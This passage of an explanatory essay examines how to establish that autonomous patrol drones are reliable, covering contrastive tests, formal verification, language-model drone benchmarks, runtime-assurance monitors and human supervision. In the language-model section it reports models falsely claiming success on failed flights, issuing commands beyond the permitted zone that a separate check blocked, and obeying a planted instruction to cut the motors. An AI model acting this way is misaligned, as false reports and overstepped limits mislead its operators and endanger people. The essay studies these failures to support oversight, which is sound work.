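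A shifted test uses data from somewhere else. On 100 ships from a sea where most fishing is offshore, the location classifier would score roughly 59 and the other classifier roughly 98. But if the fishing boats in the new sea also stay near the coast, the location classifier passes again. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns more generally that a high score in new conditions may be an accident and doesn't guarantee reliability.

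In a contrastive test, testers change one input and keep the rest the same. For example, they take a picture of a fishing boat 5 kilometres offshore, change the recorded position to 50 kilometres and run both classifiers again. If a classifier's label switches to "tanker", that classifier is relying on position. Ten pictures would probably be enough, so this test would probably take the least work of the new tests. However, if a classifier judges distance from a strip of coastline in the background, changing the recorded position has no effect, and testers would have to edit out the coast.

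*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) checks a prostate cancer model for cases where the predicted risk moves the wrong way as a single input rises. Testers could check a ship classifier similarly by blurring a picture step by step. If the classifier becomes more confident as the ship becomes harder to see, something is wrong with its logic, even if it scores well.

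All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right factor. When nobody does, the method in *Predicting is not Understanding* can partly help. It trains several models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on other data. The more such models it finds, the more loosely the data determine the rule. A team could then look at the ships on which the models disagree, and might notice that most are fishing boats far from land.

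### Observing, orienting, deciding and acting

A wrong report can have many causes. The Department of Defense divides an autonomous system's work into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing and acting involve the outside world, but the other two stages take place entirely in software. Orienting means interpreting the sensor data using the system's map, settings and mission plan. The table applies these stages to the patrol drone.

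| Stage | What happens | Possible fault | What testers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Camera, radar and receivers turn signals into data | Salt on the lens blurs every picture | Noise, calibration, and whether the drone detects that a sensor is failing |
| Orient | Software concludes that a ferry is 8 km ahead | It relies on distance from shore | How far the conclusion depends on the initial settings |
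| Decide | Software chooses to approach, carry on or go home | It investigates one more ship with too little fuel | Conflicting goals, fuel budgets, unusual situations |
| Act | The drone turns, aims its camera and stores a report | The camera mount sticks | The aircraft's limits, backup equipment and stability |

Testing each stage separately isn't enough, because a small error in one can grow in the next. Suppose the drone's compass is 2 degrees off. That puts a ship 10 kilometres away about 350 metres from its true position. When the drone sees the ship again from another angle, the software may record two ships and send the drone to investigate the second, wasting fuel on a vessel it has already identified. The compass is nearly right, and the other parts work as designed. The Department of Defense warns that whole systems can fail in this way even when their components are "fully functioning".

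To trace an error to its source, testers need to know what happened at each stage. The department recommends cognitive instrumentation, meaning built-in tools that record the system's internal states, such as its sensor readings, its picture of the surroundings and the path to each decision. Suppose the patrol drone reports a ferry as a tanker. That error could have several causes, each needing a different repair. If the log contains a blurred picture, the fault is probably in the camera. If the picture is sharp but the classifier gave "tanker" 51 per cent and "ferry" 49, the software may need more training pictures of ferries. If the classifier gave "ferry" 90 per cent and the report still read "tanker", a programmer has made a mistake in the code that turns the classifier's output into the report.

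The department calls this an emerging solution and admits that the tools are expensive to build, make testing more complex, and can produce more data than anyone can analyse. A neural network with a million internal values, recorded ten times a second at four bytes each, would fill about 3.5 terabytes in a 24-hour patrol. Engineers therefore have to choose what to record before they know what will go wrong. If a drone crashes at sea, its log may also be lost.

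The more basic limit is that a record of internal states may not explain them. The department imagines a vehicle whose camera software seems to recognise stop signs but reacts to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The log would contain "stop sign" and thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "red". The department accepts that AI components may need further tools to explain their outputs. Cognitive instrumentation works much better for a route planner, where the log can list each route the software considered and how much fuel each would have used.

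### What a proof can establish

For some small neural networks, engineers can go beyond samples and logs and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a specification in every case the specification covers. A well-known example involves ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises uncrewed aircraft to turn to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Engineers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

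Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It then scores five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One option is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The others are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

Earlier testing of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to eliminate that possibility for particular kinds of mistake.

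Each network has 300 internal nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we know which nodes are on, meaning that they pass on their totals, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input in a given range leads to forbidden advice. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible patterns of on and off. The method, called Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It looks for a forbidden case while temporarily letting some nodes' outputs disagree with their inputs, then repairs those nodes one at a time. It tries a node both on and off only when repeated repairs don't work. Often, settling about a tenth of the nodes determined the rest. The search either gives engineers an example of the fault or runs out of possibilities, which shows that the fault can't occur.

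These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" in certain cases with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Never rank "clear of conflict" worst in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
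| Advise a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| Never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large height difference and previous advice of "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 41 proofs in the second row took about four and a half days of computing. People judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. No proof could have settled this, because it depended on what the system ought to do. The failure in the last row was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

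These proofs are stronger evidence than any number of successful encounters, but only for the properties listed. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, and left that for later work. The proofs also take the five input numbers as given, so they don't apply to a paraglider that the drone never detects. The verification software rounded its numbers, and although it checked that the accumulated error stayed small, its makers acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the results.

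They also checked whether a small change in the inputs could change the advice. For one of five test points, they proved that no change of up to 0.025, in the network's own units, could alter the advice, but they found a change within 0.05 that did. They could prove this kind of stability for all inputs at once only on small networks.

A ship classifier is harder to verify because it takes in thousands of pixels instead of five numbers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. Correct behaviour is also harder to specify, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels are ferries, as engineers do for "directly ahead". Engineers can instead require that small changes to a picture not change the label. The location classifier would pass that test perfectly because it ignores the picture, so a correct proof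 would make the worse classifier look better.

The Department of Defense likewise treats formal proofs as one piece of evidence alongside test results. It notes that proofs need expensive expertise, become difficult for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

### Drones directed by language models

Some researchers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn plain-language requests into drone commands. These models can't be proven correct. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, point out that such a model has billions of parameters and that there is no formal specification of a correct answer to a plain-language request. They tested the models by having them fly drones.

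The language model runs on the ground and chooses high-level commands, while an ordinary autopilot keeps the aircraft stable. The benchmark has ten missions. One is to take off, hold for about ten seconds and land. Another is to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return. Eleven models flew eight of the missions up to five times each on two simulated autopilots, and smaller trials covered the other missions and more models. That made 1,037 scored trials, including 27 real flights by small quadcopters in netted cages, with a ceiling of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres per second. Of the real flights, 25 passed.

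Ramos Silva and Burke scored each trial from flight records that the model couldn't alter, so the benchmark measures outcomes. The model reported success in 62 of the 124 failed trials. One model reported its mission complete in the same message that gave its position as 1,209 metres from the launch point it should have returned to.

They conclude that a model's own report is not evidence of what the aircraft did, which is a slight overstatement. If the models also reported all 913 successful trials as successes, 62 of their 975 claims of success were false, or about one in 16, whereas about one in eight of all trials failed. A report of success is therefore some evidence, but far too weak to rely on for a patrol that nobody else observed.

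The researchers read all 62 transcripts to find out why the model had made false reports. In 5, the control software had wrongly told the model that the mission was complete. In 23, the software had sent a true message that was easy to misread, usually "success" when it had accepted a command to move but the aircraft hadn't yet moved. In the other 34, nothing in the messages supported the model's claim. Better wording could prevent many of the 23 but none of the 34, which the researchers could not have learned from the failure count alone.

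The ten-second hold is another case where the decision logic explains the score. The hold lasted between 8 and 12 seconds in only 26 of 110 trials. A language model has no clock, and in this system it could let time pass only by issuing another command, which took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. We can therefore predict trouble with any task that has a deadline, including untested ones. Counting the hold also reduced the number of models that passed at least 90 per cent of the routine missions on one autopilot from eight of eleven to one.

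A perfect outcome can also hide poor decisions. In one mission, the model was asked to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted zone. The aircraft stayed inside the zone in all 110 trials, but the model declined to go in only 48 of them. In the other 62 it gave the command, and a separate software check blocked it. The system scored 100 per cent, while the models made the right decision 44 per cent of the time.

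The benchmark is a limited measure of reliability. Five passes in five trials of a mission show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a model succeeds more than 55 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated 17 trials that had passed, 14 passed again. They also reran some failed trials after fixing faults in their own software and replaced the original results, but never replaced passes, so they describe the affected rates as upper estimates. On the mission closest to a patrol, a survey lasting more than ten minutes, 3 of 9 trials passed. A simple script did better than the models on the fixed tasks it flew, and the models were more useful when the request left something open, such as which hospital to fly to. The models also need a working link to the aircraft, so a patrol drone out of contact would have neither its language model nor its crew to direct it.

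In *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026), the language model instead writes a complete program before take-off, so part of the decision logic exists as text that someone can read. AeroEval first checks that the program uses valid commands and appears to do what the user asked. It then runs the program in a simulator and checks the flight path. If either check fails, it returns a diagnosis to the language model, which tries again.

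The code check and the path check found different faults. With only the code check, delivery programs hit a building in 8 of 10 runs, and all 10 farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field. Of 293 programs written for more complex missions, 151 passed the code check, but 103 of those failed in simulated flight or in the path check. With up to three rewrites, 44 per cent of runs succeeded using the code check alone, 56 per cent using the path check alone and 88 per cent using both. With up to 15 attempts, the full system completed 44 of 50 runs, compared with 17 of 50 for a program written once without it. On a separate set of 20 navigation tasks, the full system raised the number completed from 11 to 19.

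The figure of 44 deserves some caution because a run counts as a success when AeroEval's own checks accept it. For the complex missions, the same language model that wrote the program also judges the path. It is given different instructions and evidence in each role, but it may make related errors in both. As a judge, it wrongly accepted 3 of 12 flights that experts had rejected. Repeated attempts make a wrong acceptance more likely. If each bad program has a one in four chance of passing the check, independently of the others, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of five will pass. The hardest mission, inspecting a radio tower, needed nearly 13 attempts on average. Twelve flights are too few to establish the error rate, and Astu and colleagues conclude that the path check isn't sufficient on its own. They also flew three accepted programs once each on a small real drone, under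 supervision and after an expert had reviewed the code, and all three flights succeeded.

AeroEval examines both a written plan and its outcome, while Ramos Silva and Burke scored outcomes and used transcripts to diagnose some of the failures. Neither tested whether the language model's reasoning was sound. The closest either came was a comparison in the drone benchmark, in which the models received a planted instruction to cut the motors while the aircraft was on the ground. One model obeyed in all ten trials with step-by-step reasoning switched off and refused every time with it switched on. This shows that the reasoning mode affected the decision, but not that the reasoning text accurately described how the model reached it.

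### Whether a good record is enough

If nobody can follow a drone's logic, can a good record justify relying on it anyway? Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a view called computational reliabilism, on which people don't need to understand a computation to be justified in believing its results. They were writing about computer simulations, and Durán later extended the view to machine learning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

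1. A large computation has too many steps for any person to check.
2. If people had to check every step before they could justifiably believe a result, they could hardly ever justifiably believe what a computer tells them.
3. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones.
4. Evidence from outside a computation can show that it is reliable.
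5. So people can be justified in believing a computer's results without following how it reached them.

The first premise is true of a large neural network but not of every part of a drone. Engineers can read the rules a drone follows when it loses its communications link, so it would be odd to judge those rules by their track record alone. Scientific practice supports the second premise, since research would stop if scientists accepted only the calculations they could follow by hand.

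The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The comparison assumes that tomorrow's conditions will be similar to today's, and the later objections address that assumption.

For the fourth premise, Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A good record is only one of these, so the slogan that a record is enough oversimplifies their view. They also require reasons to trust the methods that supply the evidence. For a ship classifier, that means trusting the test pictures, the people who labelled them and whatever those people used to check the labels. Durán and Formanek admit they can't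 say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) uses a real case to distinguish a system's record from its reliability. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. By their measure it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's eyes.

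It seems an expert could reject the location classifier by the same reasoning, since any sailor knows that moving a ship doesn't change its type, but only after learning that the classifier relies on position. Everyone knew that Wu and Zhang's network used only faces, whereas the ship classifier receives both a picture and a position. Durán's approach therefore sometimes requires a fact about the software's logic, though not a detailed one. A contrastive test can show what the classifier depends on without showing how it calculates the answer. That seems to me the strongest reason to treat such tests as a middle course between counting results and examining how the software works.

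The objection from new conditions is that a good record may hold only by luck. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) puts this in terms of safety, as the theory of knowledge uses the word: a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The location classifier's reports were true in the test waters, but a slight change in where the boats were fishing would have made many of them false. On this view, a coast guard that believed those reports had true beliefs but not knowledge.

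A reliabilist can answer that the classifier was never reliable over the right range of conditions. Durán allows for this by describing some algorithms as only locally reliable. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The answer is fair, but a coast guard still has to decide which conditions are similar enough to those where the software has proved reliable, and it can't do that well without some idea of what the software relies on.

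Explanations can mislead people who want to understand how a system makes decisions. Researchers usually explain a neural network with a second, simpler program. Durán describes one called LIME, which might attribute a diagnosis of flu mainly to sneezing and a headache. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model may not be enough. Its example is two models that both predict a phenomenon without error, though only one is organised as the phenomenon is. An accurate explanation of either describes only that model, so a scientist who has just one of them can't tell whether its explanation is also true of the world.

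Explanations can also become inaccurate as conditions change. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that established methods for guaranteeing a model's performance apply to its predictions, not to explanations of them. A program that correctly highlighted the hull in summer pictures might highlight the wrong thing in winter, when the light is different and there are few examples. A convincing picture can also increase people's trust without making the drone any better.

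The argument about the two perfect models matters less for a patrol drone than for a scientist. A coast guard needs to know whether its classifier relies on something that is about to change, and an accurate explanation can show this even if the classifier doesn't capture the nature of ships. An inaccurate explanation is still a risk, so if LIME or a similar program indicates that a classifier relies on the hull, testers should still change the recorded position and check whether the label stays the same.

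## Onboard monitors that limit what a drone can do

When nobody can verify how a drone's main software makes decisions, engineers can add a simpler monitor that overrules the software when the drone is about to cross a limit. They call this runtime assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 design called Simplex, in which a simple, thoroughly checked controller can take over from a complicated one.

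Suppose a neural network plans the patrol drone's route near a border. Runtime assurance would then work like this:

1. The network proposes an action, such as turning east to photograph a ship.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's path and checks whether the drone could still turn away from the border in time.
3. If it could, a switch passes the network's command to the autopilot. If not, the switch gives control to a backup, a short program that turns the drone away.
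4. The network regains control once the drone is well inside its limits.

The switch needs a separate rule for returning control to the network. If it took control 2 kilometres from the border and returned it at the same distance, the network would immediately steer the drone back toward the ship, and the two programs could alternate every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. They can prevent this by setting separate distances, such as 2 kilometres for taking control and 4 for returning it. The drone might still fly back and forth between the two lines repeatedly, so the network should also be required to remove that ship from its plan.

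### How early the switch has to act

If the patrol drone is flying straight at the border from 500 metres away, it is still in permitted airspace, but it will cross the border even if it starts turning immediately, because it needs about a kilometre to turn at 20 degrees of bank. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still keep the drone from crossing if it started now, which is a stricter test than checking whether the drone has already crossed.

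For the patrol drone, with a wind of 15 metres per second blowing towards the border, the distance adds up as follows.

| What uses up the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Turning radius in still air | 1,010 |
| Extra drift towards the border during the turn | 430 |
| Five seconds to detect the problem, switch and roll into the turn | 375 |
| Position error with satellite navigation | 20 |
| Total | 1,835 |

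If the drone loses satellite navigation, position error soon matters more than everything else. After two hours on an inertial system no better than the D-21's, the switch would have to act about 7.4 kilometres from the border, and that distance would have to grow by another 2.8 kilometres every hour. After about six and a half hours it would reach 20 kilometres, and the switch would act on a drone patrolling that far from the border. A monitor that kept the original 1.8-kilometre margin could let the drone cross the border while its own map showed it safely inside.

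Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor of this kind on the X-62, a modified F-16 fighter. It repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. If *h*(*s*) is the distance to the nearest limit *s* seconds into that simulated turn, the safety margin is

*m* = the smallest value of *h*(*s*) for *s* between 0 and *T*,

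where *T* is how far ahead the monitor looks. The manoeuvre also has to end in a state that the backup can maintain.

The monitor blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. The backup's share of control is exp(−*βm*), where *m* is the margin and *β* sets how sharply the backup takes over. If engineers measured the margin in seconds and set *β* to 0.1, the backup would have 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 30 seconds, 61 per cent at 5 seconds and all of it at zero.

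In September 2024 a human pilot stood in for the untrusted software and tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor and ceiling and a boundary on the map. The monitor passed all 14 tests over five flights. The forces on the aircraft briefly exceeded their limit by fractions of a *g*, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the monitor's model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot and the backup worked against each other.

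A pilot trying to break the rules is a harder test than ordinary flying, but 14 passes in 14 attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The model also ignored wind, which matters more for a slow drone than for a fighter. The wind in the table lengthens the slow drone's turn by more than 40 per cent. Singletary heads a company that develops safety software for robots, so he has an interest in the method's success.

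### What engineers still have to prove

With a monitor, engineers can show that the patrol drone will stay out of forbidden airspace without having to prove that its route-planning network will never send it there. They can instead examine the monitor, the switch and the backup, which may be simple enough for formal verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network can propose any route, but it controls the aircraft only while the monitor allows it.

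The current aviation standard takes this approach. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving complex software safe at the design stage. ASTM, the standards organisation that publishes it, still lists that edition in its 2026 volume. Under the standard, designers can use commercial software whose source code they can't see, and they can upgrade the complex software after approval with fewer changes to the approval itself.

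An onboard monitor could ease the problem of weekly updates, which otherwise keep resetting a drone's flight record. If only the route planner changes, hours flown with the same monitor, switch and backup are still some evidence of whether the drone will stay within its limits. They are weaker evidence if the new planner pushes against those limits more often or in new ways.

A monitor reduces how much must be proven, but not the level of assurance required. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who described the standard while its second edition was still in draft, the monitor, switch and backup must meet the same level that the complex software would have needed. The Department of Defense adds that a monitor makes the whole system more complex, uses computing power and needs verification too.

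For the drone to respect its limits whatever the network proposes, four things have to be true:

- Engineers can express every limit that matters in terms the monitor can measure.
- The monitor's data are right, or wrong by no more than the margin allows.
- Wherever the network is allowed to fly, the backup can keep the drone within its limits.
- The monitor, switch and backup do what their designers intended.

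Ordinary verification can establish whether the programs do what their designers intended. The rest depends partly on the world outside the software.

### Whether engineers can state the limits

"Too close to the ground" is harder to define than a border, because every aircraft has to get close to the ground to land. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16s, handles this by intervening only at the last moment. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a crash from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*, though the pilot can override it.

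Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. One was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre while the jet was heading for the ground, so the intervention was very likely necessary. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The saves are good evidence that a monitor can work in service, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

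In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) measured failures and false alarms in a NASA version of the system tuned for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions, it prevented a crash 98.5 per cent of the time and failed in roughly 900. When they ran it on the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30 per cent of them, especially around airports. Practice landings caused some of these false alarms, and errors in the recorded altitudes caused others.

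Hook and colleagues concluded that this version needed more tuning. Engineers can make a monitor less sensitive, but it may miss more real dangers. They can also switch it off near runways, which removes the protection there. An unneeded climb over open sea would interrupt the patrol drone's pictures for a few minutes, but a climb on every approach to the runway could keep it from landing.

NASA has tried to extend this work to aircraft with no pilot. Hook and Skoog describe how it moved from fighters to small drones and light aircraft in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. One NASA project aimed to fly part of an autonomous mission without a communications link or a safety pilot, and proposed runtime assurance as a possible way to make that acceptable.

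### Whether the data are right

On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed twice on the aircraft carrier USS *George H.W. Bush*. On its third approach, it was about four miles from the ship when one of its three navigation computers disagreed with the other two. The drone broke off the landing without a human command, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013).

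Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) reports that the X-47B pulled up and waited for instructions, and the test team then sent it to an airfield ashore. People often describe this as a drone diverting itself, but the drone decided only to break off the landing. A drone out of contact would also have had to choose the airfield. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* calls the error minor and says the programme also flew five planned tests of the same break-off function. The unplanned abort is more persuasive than those tests because nobody had arranged the fault, but it is only one case.

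Two computers still agreed, so the drone could have continued. But if those two had then disagreed, it could have detected the fault but not identified which computer was wrong. Breaking off while a majority still agreed was the cautious choice so close to a crowded deck.

Voting helps only if the computers make different mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, notes that the main worry about duplicated digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, but that doesn't help if all the computers receive the same false navigation signal. They would agree on the wrong position, and the border monitor would let the drone cross.

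### Whether the backup is safe everywhere

Nagarajan and colleagues would let the complex software operate only in situations where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers have to supply it or forbid the drone to operate in that situation.

A small quadcopter can stop and hover as its backup. Singletary and colleagues report that one stopped from more than 100 kilometres an hour without crossing a vertical boundary. The patrol drone has fixed wings, so it must keep moving. If its backup only held a 20-degree bank, each circle would take about 106 seconds, during which a wind of 15 metres per second would carry the drone 1.6 kilometres downwind. In an hour it would drift 54 kilometres, possibly across another border. The backup therefore has to correct for wind, which makes it more complicated and dependent on navigation.

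The patrol drone also has to keep enough fuel to get home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that most monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions. It proposes that a self-driving car should also check whether it could still finish its journey within its remaining budget after following a command. The drone's monitor could similarly refuse a detour that would use fuel needed for the flight home, though the monitor would have to estimate the wind along the whole route.

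### Checking a plan against outside evidence

A drone can stay within all its physical limits and still waste its mission on a bad decision. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a cognition envelope, an external check on whether a decision makes sense given the evidence, the uncertainty and the resources it would use.

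One such monitor is designed for small drones that search for missing people. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, an AI model describes it, judges whether it belongs to the missing person and proposes where to search next. A separate program that contains no language model then estimates how likely the person is to be in each area. It bases this estimate on how far the person could have walked over that terrain since the last sighting and how strongly people tend to follow features such as trails and shorelines.

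The envelope rates a proposed area by its rank among all the areas and by its probability relative to the best one. It uses both because rank alone can mislead. If ten areas each have a probability of about 10 per cent, the lowest-ranked is almost as good a choice as the highest. The envelope accepts a plan if both measures are high enough, sends it to a person if at least one passes a lower threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The thresholds loosen when the probabilities are spread evenly. Another program checks how much time and battery power a plan would use.

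The researchers wrote ten search scenarios, five based on real searches, and made 350 tests by varying the clue, the weather, the drones' condition and the time elapsed. The AI model correctly judged the clue's relevance in 57 of 60 cases. Before taking the new clue into account, the envelope classified the resulting search plans as follows.

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
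|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last sighting | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope was stricter about remote clues, as it should have been. But nobody had independently marked each plan as good or bad, so the percentages don't show how many bad plans the envelope caught or how many good ones it blocked.

When the researchers let the envelope update its map with the new clue, it accepted more plans in both groups. They suggest this could allow the drones more autonomy. I am less sure, because the map changes only if the AI model classifies the clue as relevant. If the model wrongly links a stray hat to a missing child, the probability on the map rises around the hat, and the envelope becomes more likely to approve a search there. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recognise that shared evidence can create this kind of bias, and that the envelope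 itself needs verification.

A drone out of contact would have nobody to review the plans in the middle column. It would carry out 53 per cent of its plans for nearby clues if it treated those plans as rejected, and 96 per cent if it treated them as accepted. The probability program's speed is another obstacle. For the largest search region, it took about a minute on a server with 26 processors, and the patrol drone flies 3.6 kilometres in that time. So far the researchers have tested the envelope on written scenarios, not in flight.

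### Why false reports are harder to stop

A border monitor needs only the drone's position, its motion and the line on the map, regardless of why the drone is heading that way. To check the report "this is a ferry", a monitor would have to identify the ship, which is the classifier's job. Engineers use a classifier because they don't have a simple, verified program that recognises ferries.

Outside evidence can help, but a cognition envelope for ships could repeat the classifier's mistakes. If it checked each label against a map of where tankers usually sail, it would approve the errors of the classifier that identifies ships by their distance from shore, because both rely on the ship's location.

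When a report is doubtful, the monitor also has no obviously safe fallback. Turning away from a border usually only delays the drone, but suppressing a report may hide the one ship the coast guard wanted to find. And a monitor that checks reports can't find a ship that the software never reported.

One partial solution is to report a ship's type only when the classifier is confident. Suppose the drone sees 40 ships in a day. The classifier is more than 90 per cent confident about 32 of them and labels 99 per cent of those correctly, but it labels only 70 per cent of the other eight correctly. Reporting every label produces about 2.7 false labels a day. Reporting only the confident ones reduces that to about 0.3 but also withholds 5.6 correct labels.

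This works only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. *GURU* cites earlier research showing that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty become less reliable when the data change, which is when users most need an independent check. The distance-based classifier would probably be very confident that a fishing boat 50 kilometres offshore was a tanker.

A second sensor gives a more independent check. Radar can estimate a ship's length, and if a ship labelled as a tanker measures 20 metres, the label is almost certainly wrong. Suppose the classifier mislabels 50 ships in 1,000, and the radar estimate conflicts with 90 per cent of the wrong labels and 4 per cent of the right ones. The drone then flags 83 labels as doubtful, 38 of which are correct, and misses 5 wrong ones. Rough seas could degrade the camera and the radar together, so the real gain may be smaller. Length also can't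 distinguish a ferry from a tanker of the same size.

The drone could send a weaker report when it is in doubt, such as "unidentified vessel, about 120 metres long" with a position, instead of sending nothing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the backup in Simplex doesn't have to do everything the advanced controller does, and the weaker report applies the same idea. Engineers can verify a measurement of length far more easily than a judgement about type, and the coast guard still learns that a ship is there. I think this should be the default for hours out of contact, although a coast guard that receives mostly reports of unidentified vessels will still have a lot of work to do to identify them.

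The drone should also keep its original images. A 24-hour patrol produces about 108 gigabytes of video at 10 megabits per second, which fits on an ordinary drive. The patrol drone stores its reports until the link returns anyway, so analysts could check the doubtful ones against the images before anyone acted on them. The analysts couldn't undo what the drone had already done, such as flying on after mistaking a smuggler's boat for a fishing boat.

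Stored images are also one of the few ways to look for ships the software missed. Analysts can check a random sample of the images in which it found nothing. If they examine 300 and find no ship, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 100 such images contains one. If a patrol produced 5,000 of these images, up to 50 could still contain a ship.

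## How much a human supervisor adds

Analysts who check a drone's stored images supervise it after the flight. A drone that somebody watches during the flight is sometimes less reliable than the same drone alone, even though supervision during the flight seems better than checking afterward and people tend to assume it can't make a drone less reliable.

### The argument for removing the supervisor

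The argument against supervision assumes that software makes errors at a known rate, and that supervisors miss some of these errors and add others by overruling the software when it is right. As the software improves, supervisors have fewer errors to catch but slightly more correct results to spoil, so past some point supervision does more harm than good.

If the machine gets a share *m* of cases wrong, and the supervisor corrects a share *c* of those errors but spoils a share *s* of the correct results, the total error is

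*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*s*.

The figures in this table are invented. A ship classifier labels 10,000 ships and gets 1 per cent wrong. An attentive supervisor catches 60 per cent of the errors but wrongly changes 0.2 per cent of the correct labels. A supervisor whose attention is split across many drones catches only 15 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes just as many correct labels.

| Supervisor | Machine errors left | Errors added | Total error |
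|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Attentive | 40 | 20 | About 0.6% |
| Divided attention | 85 | 20 | About 1.05% |

With these figures, a supervisor has to catch at least 19.8 per cent of the errors to be worth having. Even the attentive supervisor does more harm than good if the software errs less than about once in 300 cases. If it mislabelled only 10 ships in 10,000, for example, the same person would correct 6 of those labels but wrongly change 20 others, leaving 24 wrong.

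### What the sum leaves out

The arithmetic is right, but the first premise often fails because the error rate changes with the conditions. If fog raises the classifier's error rate from 1 to 10 per cent, even the distracted supervisor corrects 150 labels and wrongly changes only 18. Supervision therefore partly protects against software that performs worse in use than in tests. This protection is weaker if the supervisor has to judge the same foggy pictures, but in this example catching just 1.8 per cent of the errors would offset the wrong changes.

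The calculation also assumes that a distracted supervisor spoils as many labels as an attentive one, but someone who hardly looks at the labels will change few of them. If the catch rate fell to 15 per cent because the supervisor checked only a quarter as many labels, the spoil rate should also fall to a quarter of its previous level. Total error would then be about 0.9 per cent, still lower than with no supervisor. Supervision increases error when the supervisor rushes through every label and keeps changing them.

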